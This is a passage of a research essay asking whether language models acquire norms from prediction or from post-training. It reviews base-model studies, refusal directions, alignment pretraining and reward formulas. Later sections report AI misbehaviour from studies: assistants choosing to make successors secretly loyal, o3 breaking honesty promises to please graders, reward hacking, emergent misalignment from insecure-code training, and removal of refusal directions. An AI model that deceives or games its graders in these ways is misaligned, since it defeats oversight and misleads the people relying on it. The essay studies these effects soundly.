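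Later work is just as mixed. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) found a difference in people's choices but not in their judgements, and lists earlier studies with conflicting results on whether psychopathy affects decisions in dilemmas at all. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* did find an effect on judgements about whether it is acceptable to frighten someone. Its explanation is that ordinary dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without responding to the victim's distress.

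*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study that tried to distinguish knowing society's moral standards from caring about them. Some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits differed from others only in what they thought society condemned, their traits should have affected both sets of answers equally. The results suggested that both their knowledge of society's standards and their own standards contribute to the differences in their judgments.

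The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Cima and colleagues made. People high in psychopathy recognise most moral wrongs, with some gaps where recognition seems to depend on feeling. This is good evidence that someone can represent norms well without caring much about them, and it fits Byrnes's view better than the claim that prediction is enough. But it isn't decisive, partly because psychopaths, as Heyes notes, also have trouble with ordinary learning unrelated to norms, so they may have learned something different from the same upbringing.

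Leibo and colleagues could also point out that people with more psychopathic traits tend to think of themselves less in moral terms. A man who sees himself as someone who takes what he can get will predict that he'll keep the wallet, and then keep it. This explains his conduct, but not why he came to see himself that way when his neighbours did not.

### An experiment that could separate the two views

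On both views, disapproval changes what people do, but they differ over why. An experiment could therefore test disapproval that carries no information about how people will behave. Suppose participants watch films of strangers taking tokens from a blue box or a green one. Onlookers frown at anyone who uses the blue box, but people who receive or see a frown use that box no less often afterwards. The participants keep watching until they can all predict equally well which box people will choose and when the onlookers will frown. Then each participant chooses a box in private, knowing that the blue one pays more.

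If disapproval works only as information about what people do, these frowns should soon stop affecting participants' choices, and how much participants care about other people's feelings should make no difference. If Byrnes is right, people with ordinary social motives should give up some money to avoid the blue box, while people high in psychopathic traits should mostly take it. All participants would have lifelong experience of frowns that did change behaviour, which might make them all a little reluctant to take the box, so the informative result would be a difference in choices between people who predict others equally well.

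A defender of the prediction view could say that the two groups saw themselves differently. The researchers should therefore ask participants beforehand which box they expect to choose, and compare people who gave the same answer. If those with weaker social motives still took the money more often, the prediction view would have great difficulty explaining the difference. But that result wouldn't show that social motives are innate, because the other participants might have acquired theirs from their parents long before the experiment.

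## What models trained only to predict do with norms: the evidence

Base models are hard to question about norms because they may respond to a question with another question. In an extreme example of this difficulty, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested three base models on multiple-choice questions about values and recorded which option number each model made most probable. In every set of questions, every model chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The paper concludes that such answers can't be read as value preferences. This difficulty helps explain why so many studies of models' values use post-trained assistants, whose answers don't show what prediction alone produces.

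An easier method is to give a base model a sentence to finish. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measures preference for each animal by averaging the probability that the model gives it as the next word across fifty openings, such as "For me, no animal compares to the". Researchers could do the same for norms, with openings like "When I find a wallet, I". But the "I" in such a sentence is whoever is likely to write it, so the method measures something like the preferences of an average narrator.

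Each of the four senses of having a norm suggests a test. If a model represents a norm, researchers should be able to recover the norm from its output or from the activity inside the network. If it conforms by default, its output should follow the norm even when the prompt names no particular character. If it cares about the norm, it should keep following the norm even when the context favors breaking it, and it should correct its own violations. If it answers for the norm, it should respond to challenges, and good reasons should change its response more than bad ones do.

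### Good deeds and good grammar

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) examined whether models distinguish between different kinds of "good". They wrote 68 sentences about actions that ranged from very wrong to very good, with varying numbers of grammatical mistakes. For example, "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" describes a noble act in ungrammatical English. People's moral ratings of the sentences were almost uncorrelated with their grammar ratings (0.05).

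Some post-trained models did much worse. The correlation was 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.46 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the Qwen model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement money on clean water for villages. In a second set of sentences, several models rated a watch or a clock as less valuable when it appeared in the description of a crime. Bad grammar, however, hardly affected the moral ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini distinguished morality from grammar about as well as people did.

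None of these ratings came from base models, which are bad at scoring sentences on a scale. For base models, Cho and colleagues looked instead at activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. They took 48 pairs of sentences, each with one good deed and one bad one, and calculated

d = (average activation for the good deeds) − (average activation for the bad deeds)

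The result, d, is a direction in the space of activations. A new sentence's moral score is how far its activation lies along that direction. Cho and colleagues found directions for grammar and for price the same way.

In the base versions of three models, the moral scores of the test sentences correlated with their grammar scores and with their price scores, so the entanglement begins before post-training. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations in the base and post-trained versions were statistically indistinguishable. In the other two models they differed, and in one layer of Mistral-Small they were 1.07 apart. Since correlations range from −1 to 1, a gap that large means the two had opposite signs, so post-training evidently did more in that layer than strengthen or weaken the existing correlation.

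This is evidence that base models represent something evaluative, but it is less clear what they represent. Abandoning one's children is unpleasant to read about as well as wrong, so the models may be representing unpleasantness. A direction that also tracks grammar and price might be closer to general approval than to any particular norm. Finding a direction in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. When Cho and colleagues removed the moral direction from post-trained models, the grammar and price ratings became more accurate, so those models were using it. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on base models.

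Base models also differ in what they favour. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) examines ten reward models, which are networks that developers train to score replies as people would, usually starting from an existing language model. Those built on Meta's Llama models gave higher scores to language about agency (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built on Google's Gemma models gave higher scores to language about communion (roughly, warmth and belonging). The difference remained when both kinds learned from the same human preferences in the same way, and Christian traced it to the scores that the pretrained models gave to words. This bias is therefore fairly durable, but scoring words about warmth highly falls short of holding that anyone ought to be kind.

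### Glubbing and television

Bear and Knobe found that people's idea of a normal amount of television lies between the average and the ideal. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) looked for the same mixture in language models. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4, a post-trained model, a hundred values for the hours people spend on it. The values averaged about 45, and each had a grade from A+ to D−. Then they asked the model to pick a sample number of glubbing hours.

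When the middle of the range got the best grades, the model's picks averaged 44.95 hours. They averaged 46.7 when high numbers got the best grades and 36.5 when low numbers did. Asked for the average, the model gave about 45 every time, so it had not misread the numbers. Nobody had told it to pick a good number. The picks shifted about 8.5 hours downwards but less than 2 upwards, and the theory doesn't explain this difference.

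For the real world, Sivaprasad and colleagues used 500 familiar quantities and asked three separate questions about each. In the case of television, they asked how many hours a person watches in a day on average, how many would be ideal, and simply how many a person watches. The measure of the shift is

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

where A is the average, I the ideal and S the answer to the plain question. The sign is +1 if the ideal is below the average and −1 if it is above, so α is positive whenever the plain answer moves towards the ideal. An earlier study with people shows how this works. They put the average at 3.38 hours and the ideal at 1.63, and their plain answer was 2.87. That gives an α of 0.51, or 29% of the way from the average to the ideal.

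This part of the study included base models. If ideals had no influence, about half of the plain answers should fall on the ideal side of the average. The actual shares were:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

Only the smallest base model's result could easily be due to chance. In the largest model, training on prediction alone accounts for 22.6 of the 27.7 percentage points by which the assistant exceeds 50%. Sivaprasad and colleagues observe that the shift seems to come from pretraining and that post-training increases it, but they say its origin needs more work.

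A system trained only to predict could lean towards ideals without having any of its own, so this result is less surprising than they suggest. Much of what people write about television is advice to watch less, and if people's own answers already mix the average with the ideal, a good predictor of those answers will mix them too.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also report that the size and direction of GPT-4's shifts had almost no correlation with people's (−0.02), which would count against this explanation. But for calories eaten per day, their list of GPT-4's answers shows an average of 2,400 and a plain answer of 3.7. That looks like a mistake, and the correlation deserves little weight until someone has checked it.

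The base-model result is the best evidence that a norm can influence a predictor's output when the prompt names no character. However, it shows a default in what the model *reports*, while conforming by default concerns what one does. A person can underestimate how much television people watch, for example, without watching less of it themselves.

### Refusals before post-training

Refusing a harmful request is closer to conduct. Base models sometimes do this, although in 2024 many researchers assumed that models learned to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave a hundred harmful requests to three base models and to the assistants built from them. The base models refused 48% on average and the assistants 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

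They then used the same kind of subtraction to find a "refusal direction" that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. This goes further than the evidence from Cho and colleagues because it shows that what base models represent affects their behavior.

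The wording of many refusals suggests that base models learned them from chatbot conversations. Kissane and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with one of several stock phrases, including "As an AI", which few human authors have had reason to write about themselves. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people posted many of its conversations online, and later base models may have learned from them. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. It compares an older model, davinci-002, to the fallout-free steel made before the first atomic tests.

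Developers may also add such text deliberately. Readers of the essay by Kissane and colleagues pointed out that the pretraining text for Qwen2, the successor to one of the models, included material written by earlier Qwen models and examples of instructions with responses. Google had filtered unsafe passages out of Gemma 2's text. A refusal by one of these base models may therefore partly copy another model's post-training. The corpus already reflected selection for how an assistant should behave.

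The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned almost entirely from text collected before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop the refusals. When one reader tested Pythia 12B, another model trained on older text, it refused 13% of harmful requests. When he added an opening that described an assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them. Some of these refusals were only claims that it couldn't understand or carry out the request, which a confused model might make without any norm against helping.

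So older text was enough to produce some refusals, though fewer or cruder ones. Whether these refusals count as conforming by default depends on the prompt. All the prompts labelled the reply as the assistant's, and Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% shows how much such a description can matter. Another reader suggested that a base model would predict much less scrupulous replies from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". If so, the experiment measured how base models predict an assistant will reply, and the word "assistant" in the prompts already described a character who tends to refuse.

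Examples in the prompt can also get a base model to act like an assistant, as Anthropic's fourteen sample conversations did in 2021. Later researchers found that, given a few examples and hints about content, base models could produce answers that resembled post-trained models' answers about as closely as those models' answers resemble each other.

### Changing what the text says about AI

The researchers in these studies didn't choose the models' training text, so they could only guess which passages produced the behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text themselves. They trained four models of 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents,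 about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

Tice and colleagues then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to its own. The base models chose the bad action at these rates:

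| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Questions that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The low figure of 6% matters most because the fourth model had seen no documents written for those questions and had generalised from descriptions of AI systems in other situations. All four base models had only predictive training, so this is good causal evidence that descriptions in the training text can change how a predictor makes an assistant behave.

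The other figures, 45% and 51%, are harder to interpret because a model choosing at random between the two options would pick the bad action 50% of the time. So would a model that always chose the first option, since Tice and colleagues presented the options in both orders. The scores are close to 50% even though the training included multiple-choice questions to make the format familiar. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model on each main version of the text, so the six-point gap might partly reflect chance differences between training runs. The experiment therefore shows much more clearly that good examples help than that ordinary talk about AI does harm.

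All four models then went through the same post-training, first on sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose training had included text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained with text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

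The timing of the good documents made little difference. Models trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. Developers could thus change an existing base model's defaults without retraining it from scratch.

These results partly answer the doubt, raised by the wallet example, that ten thousand sermons might teach a model only how priests talk. Tice and colleagues added mostly descriptions, including mock news articles and film plots, and these changed what the assistant chose. But researchers decided which behaviour the documents would show and instructed other language models to write them, so defenders of the selection view can accept the result.

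Tice and colleagues say they measured how a model predicts that an AI assistant will act. A model trained on thousands of stories in which AI systems turn down power will predict that the next one will do the same. They acknowledge that one-off choices between two options are a simple measure, and that their models were too small for long tasks with tools, where an assistant might have to give something up to keep to a norm.

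### Keeping to a norm when the text pulls away

The training loss gives some reason to expect base models to do badly on the test for caring. Suppose that, in the wallet example, a network gave finders in crime novels the newsletters' 95% chance of returning the wallet instead of their own 45%. Its expected loss on the novels would be

−0.45 ln 0.95 − 0.55 ln 0.05 ≈ 1.67 nats

whereas a network that adapted to the novels would have a loss of 0.69. Training therefore pushes a predictor to drop a norm as soon as the context suggests that the people in the text don't follow it. It could persist only where writers of every kind agree.

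Research on beliefs fits this expectation loosely. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared twelve base models with their post-trained versions, and gave the base models earlier conversation as a plain transcript. In most base models, most beliefs about the locations of cities were highly stable, while beliefs about the uses of medicines and the meanings of words varied more. The study didn't include norms, but novels and newsletters agree much less about whether to return a wallet than about where Paris is, so one would expect judgements about wallets to be less stable.

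Post-training doesn't make models keep the same priorities in every role either. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten post-trained models scenarios in which values conflicted, such as a government plan to monitor all data to prevent terrorism. A model put more weight on safety when asked to speak as a security official and more on privacy when asked to speak as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of the 100 pairings of ten models with ten values, support for the value was highest in the favourable role, lowest in the opposing role and in between with no role. Negative framing reduced support for some values more than others.

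This is weak evidence against commitment, since a barrister can argue a case without giving up her own views, and it isn't direct evidence about base models. At most, it shows that stable priorities across contexts are hard to find even in models whose developers have tried to produce them.

The other half of the test is whether a model corrects its own breaches. None of these experiments gave a base model the chance to break a norm and then correct the breach. Such an experiment would also face a difficulty that doesn't arise with people, because a network receives only the text so far. The woman who steps in front of an old man knows that she did it, but if the text includes an insult, the network's probabilities for the next word are exactly the same whether it produced the insult or a researcher typed it.

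Researchers could still look for something like self-correction. They could insert a breach that a model would hardly ever write itself, such as a scrupulous narrator suddenly pocketing a wallet, and see whether the model tends to continue the story by having him return it. They could then repeat the test in a story where everyone steals. If the narrator still returned the wallet, and did so more often than comparable characters in human stories, it would be hard to explain the correction as accurate prediction. If he returned it about as often as those characters do, the result would show only that the model had learned how such stories go.

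### When someone says it is wrong

The last test is also hard to apply to a base model, which has no settled way of interpreting whom a challenge addresses. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, a 2026 study of how models give in to users' mistaken opinions, ran into this problem when it compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The usual prompt was "I believe the answer is", followed by a wrong option. For the base model, the study replaced this with a statement that the wrong option was the answer, on the grounds that post-training is what establishes that "I" is the user and "you" the model.

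The researchers examined attention heads, components of a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They picked the ten early heads that responded most strongly to the wrong opinion in the post-trained model. These heads had more than twice the effect there that they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051), though picking them this way slightly biases the comparison toward that result. The smaller effect in the base model suggests that it already had some of the machinery for going along with what it has just read.

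Those questions were about facts, though, and going along with a bare assertion isn't responding to a reason. A test for norms might use a dialogue in which Ruth accuses a man of pushing into a queue. In one version he says that the clerk told him to come straight back, and in another he says that he is wearing new shoes. Researchers could compare the probability the model assigns to Ruth accepting each excuse. A good base model would very likely assign a higher probability to her accepting the first, since people often draw such distinctions when they argue about queues.

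That would show that the model represents which excuses count, but it would not make the model answerable for the norm. Ruth is a character, and nobody can hold her to her verdict in the next text, where the same model might write a woman who thinks new shoes are a good excuse.

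## Is later training different in kind from prediction?

Hume's law does not support the idea that norms enter a model in post-training. The idea is natural because people mark replies as right or wrong at this stage, by comparing pairs of them or writing down principles they should follow. A base model may write a scene in which Ruth accepts one excuse for queue-jumping and rejects another, but nobody has marked either verdict as right.

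### Preferences are records too

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri argues that a ranking of two replies records only which one somebody picked. Suppose an annotator paid by a company to compare replies picks the one that tells a user to hand in a lost wallet. She may believe in honesty, or she may have clicked on a whim, misread the other reply, followed what she thought was her employer's view, or tried to influence future models. The record is the same in each case, and more rankings would not remove the ambiguity.

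In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own replies in light of written principles, then learns from the revisions. This looks more promising because a principle such as "be honest" is already a norm, but Spizzirri points out that the model still learns only a description of which revisions count as compliant.

Spizzirri aims this argument at AI safety methods, but it also undermines the claim that selection can produce norms when prediction can't. If pretraining can't produce norms because its data are descriptive, post-training can't either, for the same reason. So someone who thinks an assistant acquired norms from its annotators' clicks can't use Hume's law to deny that a base model acquired some from novels.

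One way out that Spizzirri considers is for developers to assume that each person has a utility function and use the data only to estimate it. He replies that this assumption is itself a hidden normative commitment. That seems too quick, since whether people have utility functions looks like a factual question. The normative step is the decision to serve whatever function the data reveal. A moral realist might say instead that enough data about people would track objective moral facts. Spizzirri answers that realists disagree about what those facts are, and that we couldn't tell whether a model had found them or had only learned the biases of our sample. He also discusses a proposal to break hard judgements into easier ones that people can check, but each approval is still a fact about what someone endorsed.

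These replies concern whether the data can justify a norm, but selection can install a norm without deriving it. A shepherd who breeds only from his gentlest dogs will probably end up with gentle dogs, although no fact about the dogs entails that dogs ought to be gentle. Training on annotators' choices can likewise make a model act honestly without showing that honesty is right. This argument defends selection well, but it applies equally to prediction, which also changes a network without proving anything. Any difference in what the two kinds of training can install must therefore come from how they work.

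### What a reward does to the probabilities

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and each is scored by a grader, which may be a person, an automatic test or a reward model. Training then makes the higher-scoring replies more probable and the others less so.

Without any restraint, this can push a model towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give a standard version, in which training tries to maximise

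average reward − β · D(new ‖ old)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the replies that the new model writes, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. The number β sets the price of drifting. The ideal solution has a simple form:

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The prompt is x, the reply is y, and r is the reward. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

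Suppose the starting model has finders return the wallet with a probability of 0.7. Graders give a return a reward of 1 and a theft a reward of 0, and β is 0.25. The formula multiplies the probability of a return by exp(1/0.25), or about 54.6, and the probability of a theft by 1. After rescaling,

p_new(return) = (0.7 × 54.6) / (0.7 × 54.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.992

The odds of a return have risen from 7:3 to about 127:1, and the average reward minus the penalty is now 0.913. The starting model scores 0.7, since it has no penalty. A model whose finders always returned the wallet would score 0.911, because the last increase in reward would be slightly smaller than the added penalty for drift. With β at 1, the ideal model's finders would return the wallet only 86% of the time.

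A model predicting the same stories would have to stay at 0.7, because moving to 0.992 would raise its expected loss from 0.61 to about 1.46. The text determines the best probability in pretraining, whereas under the reward the best probability depends on the starting point, the size of the reward and the penalty for moving away from that starting point.

Because the formula only multiplies old probabilities, an output that starts at zero stays at zero, however large its reward. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but training can only reward outputs the model produces, so very rare outputs are nearly as hard to promote. Suppose that in one story in a billion the finder hires a detective to trace the owner, and that graders give this a reward of 1 too. Its probability rises to about 1.4 in a billion. Two outputs with the same reward keep the same relative odds, so the reward doesn't favour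 the detective over an ordinary return.

### The same probabilities by another route

One can't tell from the final probabilities which kind of training produced them. A base model would also reach 0.992 if 99.2% of the finders in its corpus returned the wallet. Christian uses the formula in reverse. For almost any two models, one can calculate a reward that would have turned the first into the second. It is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the second model's probability to the first's, plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The heading "From the parish newsletter" raised the chance of an honest finder from 0.70 to 0.95 without any reward. With β at 0.25, a reward of about 0.52 for honesty would have had the same effect.

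Later training still differs from pretraining in its process. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on why training produces some motives rather than others, starts from the premise that a pattern in a model's thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads to that pattern being selected. In pretraining, a pattern spreads if it helps to fit existing text, which the model's outputs cannot affect. In reinforcement learning, a habit of working out what the grader will reward can lead to the rewards that strengthen the habit. This seems the best candidate for a difference in kind, and it does not depend on whether the data are descriptive.

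### How much each stage contributes

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes uses "somewhat-made-up" figures to illustrate his view that models get most of their ability from pretraining. If asked for a difficult mathematical proof, a network with random weights would produce a correct one with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The probability rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings from people or other models, and 30% after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten gained. Byrnes concludes that post-training mostly favours some of a model's existing patterns over others.

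This scale makes pretraining look more important, because most of the 47 powers of ten come from learning to write mathematics at all instead of random characters. Someone who needed the proof would care more about the step from 1% to 30%. The example also concerns ability, whereas when we study values we assume the model can write a sensible story and look at how the story ends. After pretraining, the model could write both endings to the wallet story, but the reward nearly eliminated one of them.

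The balance between pretraining and later training may also be changing. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reinforcement learning now uses at least as much computation as pretraining, on very different data, so a model may drift from the character instruction tuning gave it. Byrnes acknowledged that his rule of thumb could fail if RLVR grew enough.

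Bhatia and colleagues measured how language models' opinions change during post-training. They post-trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and, at many points in training, asked them 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across eleven topics. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Instruction tuning, which keeps the predictive loss, had large effects. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, almost entirely in the first tenth of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and responses, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. In both cases the model moved towards its examples, since about 72%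 of the relevant passages in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular collections of better and worse replies, and report that this changed the models' opinions very little. That somewhat understates the effect, because on climate change one method raised support by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration. Still, most of the shifts were small, probably because, as the researchers found, the better and worse replies usually differed in style and seldom took different sides.

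To check this, the researchers made 9,453 pairs of replies that did take opposing sides. Training directly on these pairs now raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive replies were preferred, but moved the model only part of the way toward opposition when the opposing replies were preferred. A method that uses a reward model and the drift penalty changed support by at most 0.02, though the change was larger when the researchers lowered the penalty's weight, β. From the formula, one would expect both the anchoring and its dependence on β.

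The study compares stages of post-training with each other, so it can't show how much of the models' values came from pretraining. It does show that values can change without a new kind of loss. The stage that most shaped the models' opinions trained them to predict the next token, as in pretraining, on examples that people had chosen. Those examples partly reflected earlier post-training, because the neutral tone of WildChat probably came from GPT-3.5, which had itself been post-trained.

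Prediction also shapes the reward models that stand in for annotators, because they keep some of the leanings their base models learned from text. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Llama gave its highest to "Freedom". When Christian tracked new pairs of such models through training, the gap between them narrowed for about a third of the training and then stopped closing. Reducing it much further seemed to take at least 100,000 comparisons. A clear gap remained in another developer's models after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method may have preserved more of the original network.

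Labels can bring judgements into pretraining. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues pretrained models on text labelled for how well it met human preferences. Christian cites their finding that this worked better than adding the preferences after pretraining.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviours after instruction tuning predicted its behaviours after reinforcement learning, but how common they were could change dramatically. Its developers made better forecasts by combining how common a behaviour was at the start with how much the reward favoured it, an idea they took from population genetics. They also found that rewards rise in proportion to how much they vary among replies to the same prompt, so there is nothing to select when all the replies score the same. With one constant fitted on a single run, this rule predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of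 0.79. If this is right, a model's values depend on the stages in combination, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage comes from each.

### Traits that nobody rewarded

When graders reward particular replies, traits they ignore can spread too. Suppose that in the starting model's stories, 40% of the finders who return the wallet go to church, as do 10% of those who keep it, which makes 31% of all finders churchgoers. Once the reward has raised the share who return it to 99.2%, about 40% of all finders will be churchgoers, although no grader rewarded churchgoing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes from its correlation with reproductive success. In a simulation where the reward ignored a certain trait, the trait became more common if it went with good actions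 and less common if it went with bad ones. If no available action displayed the trait, its frequency couldn't change.

Narrow training can have even broader effects. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to plant security flaws in code, and the models then spoke of harming people. They learned from examples with the predictive loss, so training can change conduct this widely without rewards. Training with rewards can also do so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models that learned to earn rewards by cheating then behaved worse on unrelated prompts. Prompts that narrow the gap between what developers intend and what they reward partly prevent this. Similarly, training on insecure code harmed the models' behavior less when users had asked for insecure code.

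In 2026, OpenAI researchers tried the reverse. They mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model's behaviour improved well beyond the situations in that data. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train a model to be honest in general. It also shows that both kinds of training can change something broader than a list of replies. That could be a concern for honesty or the network's estimate of which character it is writing, and we can't tell which from broad effects alone.

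### What a model endorses and what it picks

If post-training made a model care about a value, one would expect that value to show in the model's choices as well as its statements. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested this with 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 settings, each pairing a country with a topic. They asked each model whether it agreed with a value, and separately asked it to choose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one going against it. On health in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power as a value but picked the action that expressed it.

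They scored the match between answers and choices from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.179. These scores overstate the gap, at least for the best model, whose answers and choices conflicted in only about 15% of cases. People also often fail to act on values they endorse, and psychologists had long called this the value–action gap.

The chosen "actions" were only sentences, and the model gave up nothing by choosing one. So even where a model's answer and choice agree, the study can't show that the model cares about the value. Where they conflict, the study gives reason not to treat a model's endorsement of a value as evidence of commitment to it. Finding out whether selection narrows or widens the gap would require running the same test on base models.

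### Pleasing the grader

Spizzirri thinks that a model that learns from a fixed reward becomes sensitive to the score and not to the moral reasons the score was meant to reflect. Similarly, a lookup table that returns "2" for "1 + 1" gives the same answer as a calculator but doesn't add. A model sensitive only to the score would behave identically in training to one sensitive to the moral reasons, but the two might behave differently elsewhere.

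The reweighting formula shows why training may not separate them. Suppose a base model's character is kind and stays kind in 60% of cases, is kind until it gets a chance to betray someone in 3%, and is grumpy or incoherent in the other 37%. Graders who never see the betrayal give the first two a reward of 1 and the third a reward of 0. With β at 0.25, the shares become about 94%, 5% and 1%. Training removes nearly all the grumpy or incoherent cases, but the ratio of steady to treacherous kindness is still twenty to one. Byrnes makes this point with pie charts in *Foom & Doom 2*. He thinks that later rewarding models for success, however they achieve it, makes the ratio worse. He bases this partly on theory and partly on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

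Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to test for the difference. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of the same model on artificial documents with opposite contents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set swapped the two. They used training rather than a prompt to convey this information because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test.

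They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a run of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents made the earlier version more honest than it had been, perhaps just because they mentioned honesty so often, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

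On fourteen coding tests, Højmark and colleagues used documents in which the grader disagreed with users or developers over trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use. The models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their responses changed much less when the disagreement was between other parties, so later versions hadn't simply become more suggestible.

This is the most direct evidence on whether selection produces caring, and it suggests that in these models it did not. A woman who cares about keeping her word doesn't stop keeping it when she hears that her employer pays by the job. The late version of o3 is more like the clerk who enforces the queue for his wages, or the robot that Byrnes expected would learn to want people to notice it following the rules.

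The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it.

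One explanation of why reward-seeking spreads does give the variety of tasks an important role. Suppose a model trains for 200 rounds, and each successful round multiplies the strength of the habit that produced the success by 1.1. The habit of working out what the grader will reward succeeds in every kind of task, but it starts a million times weaker than the habits suited to particular tasks. If there is only one kind of task, its special habit grows just as fast and stays a million times stronger. If there are ten equally common kinds, each special habit grows in only 20 rounds while the general habit grows in all 200, so the general habit ends up about 28 times stronger than any of them.

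*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a more careful toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate from any nonzero starting probability if there is enough variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. Such measurements could help check whether variety has the effect the toy model predicts.

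Honesty could also be a successful strategy in every kind of task if every grader could recognise and reward it. But when a grader mistakes a plausible lie for the truth, reward-seeking has an advantage over honesty. Pretraining has its own faults, since the model also learns from deceptive and flattering text, but it gives reward-seeking no such advantage, because a next-token predictor can't lower its loss by impressing anyone.
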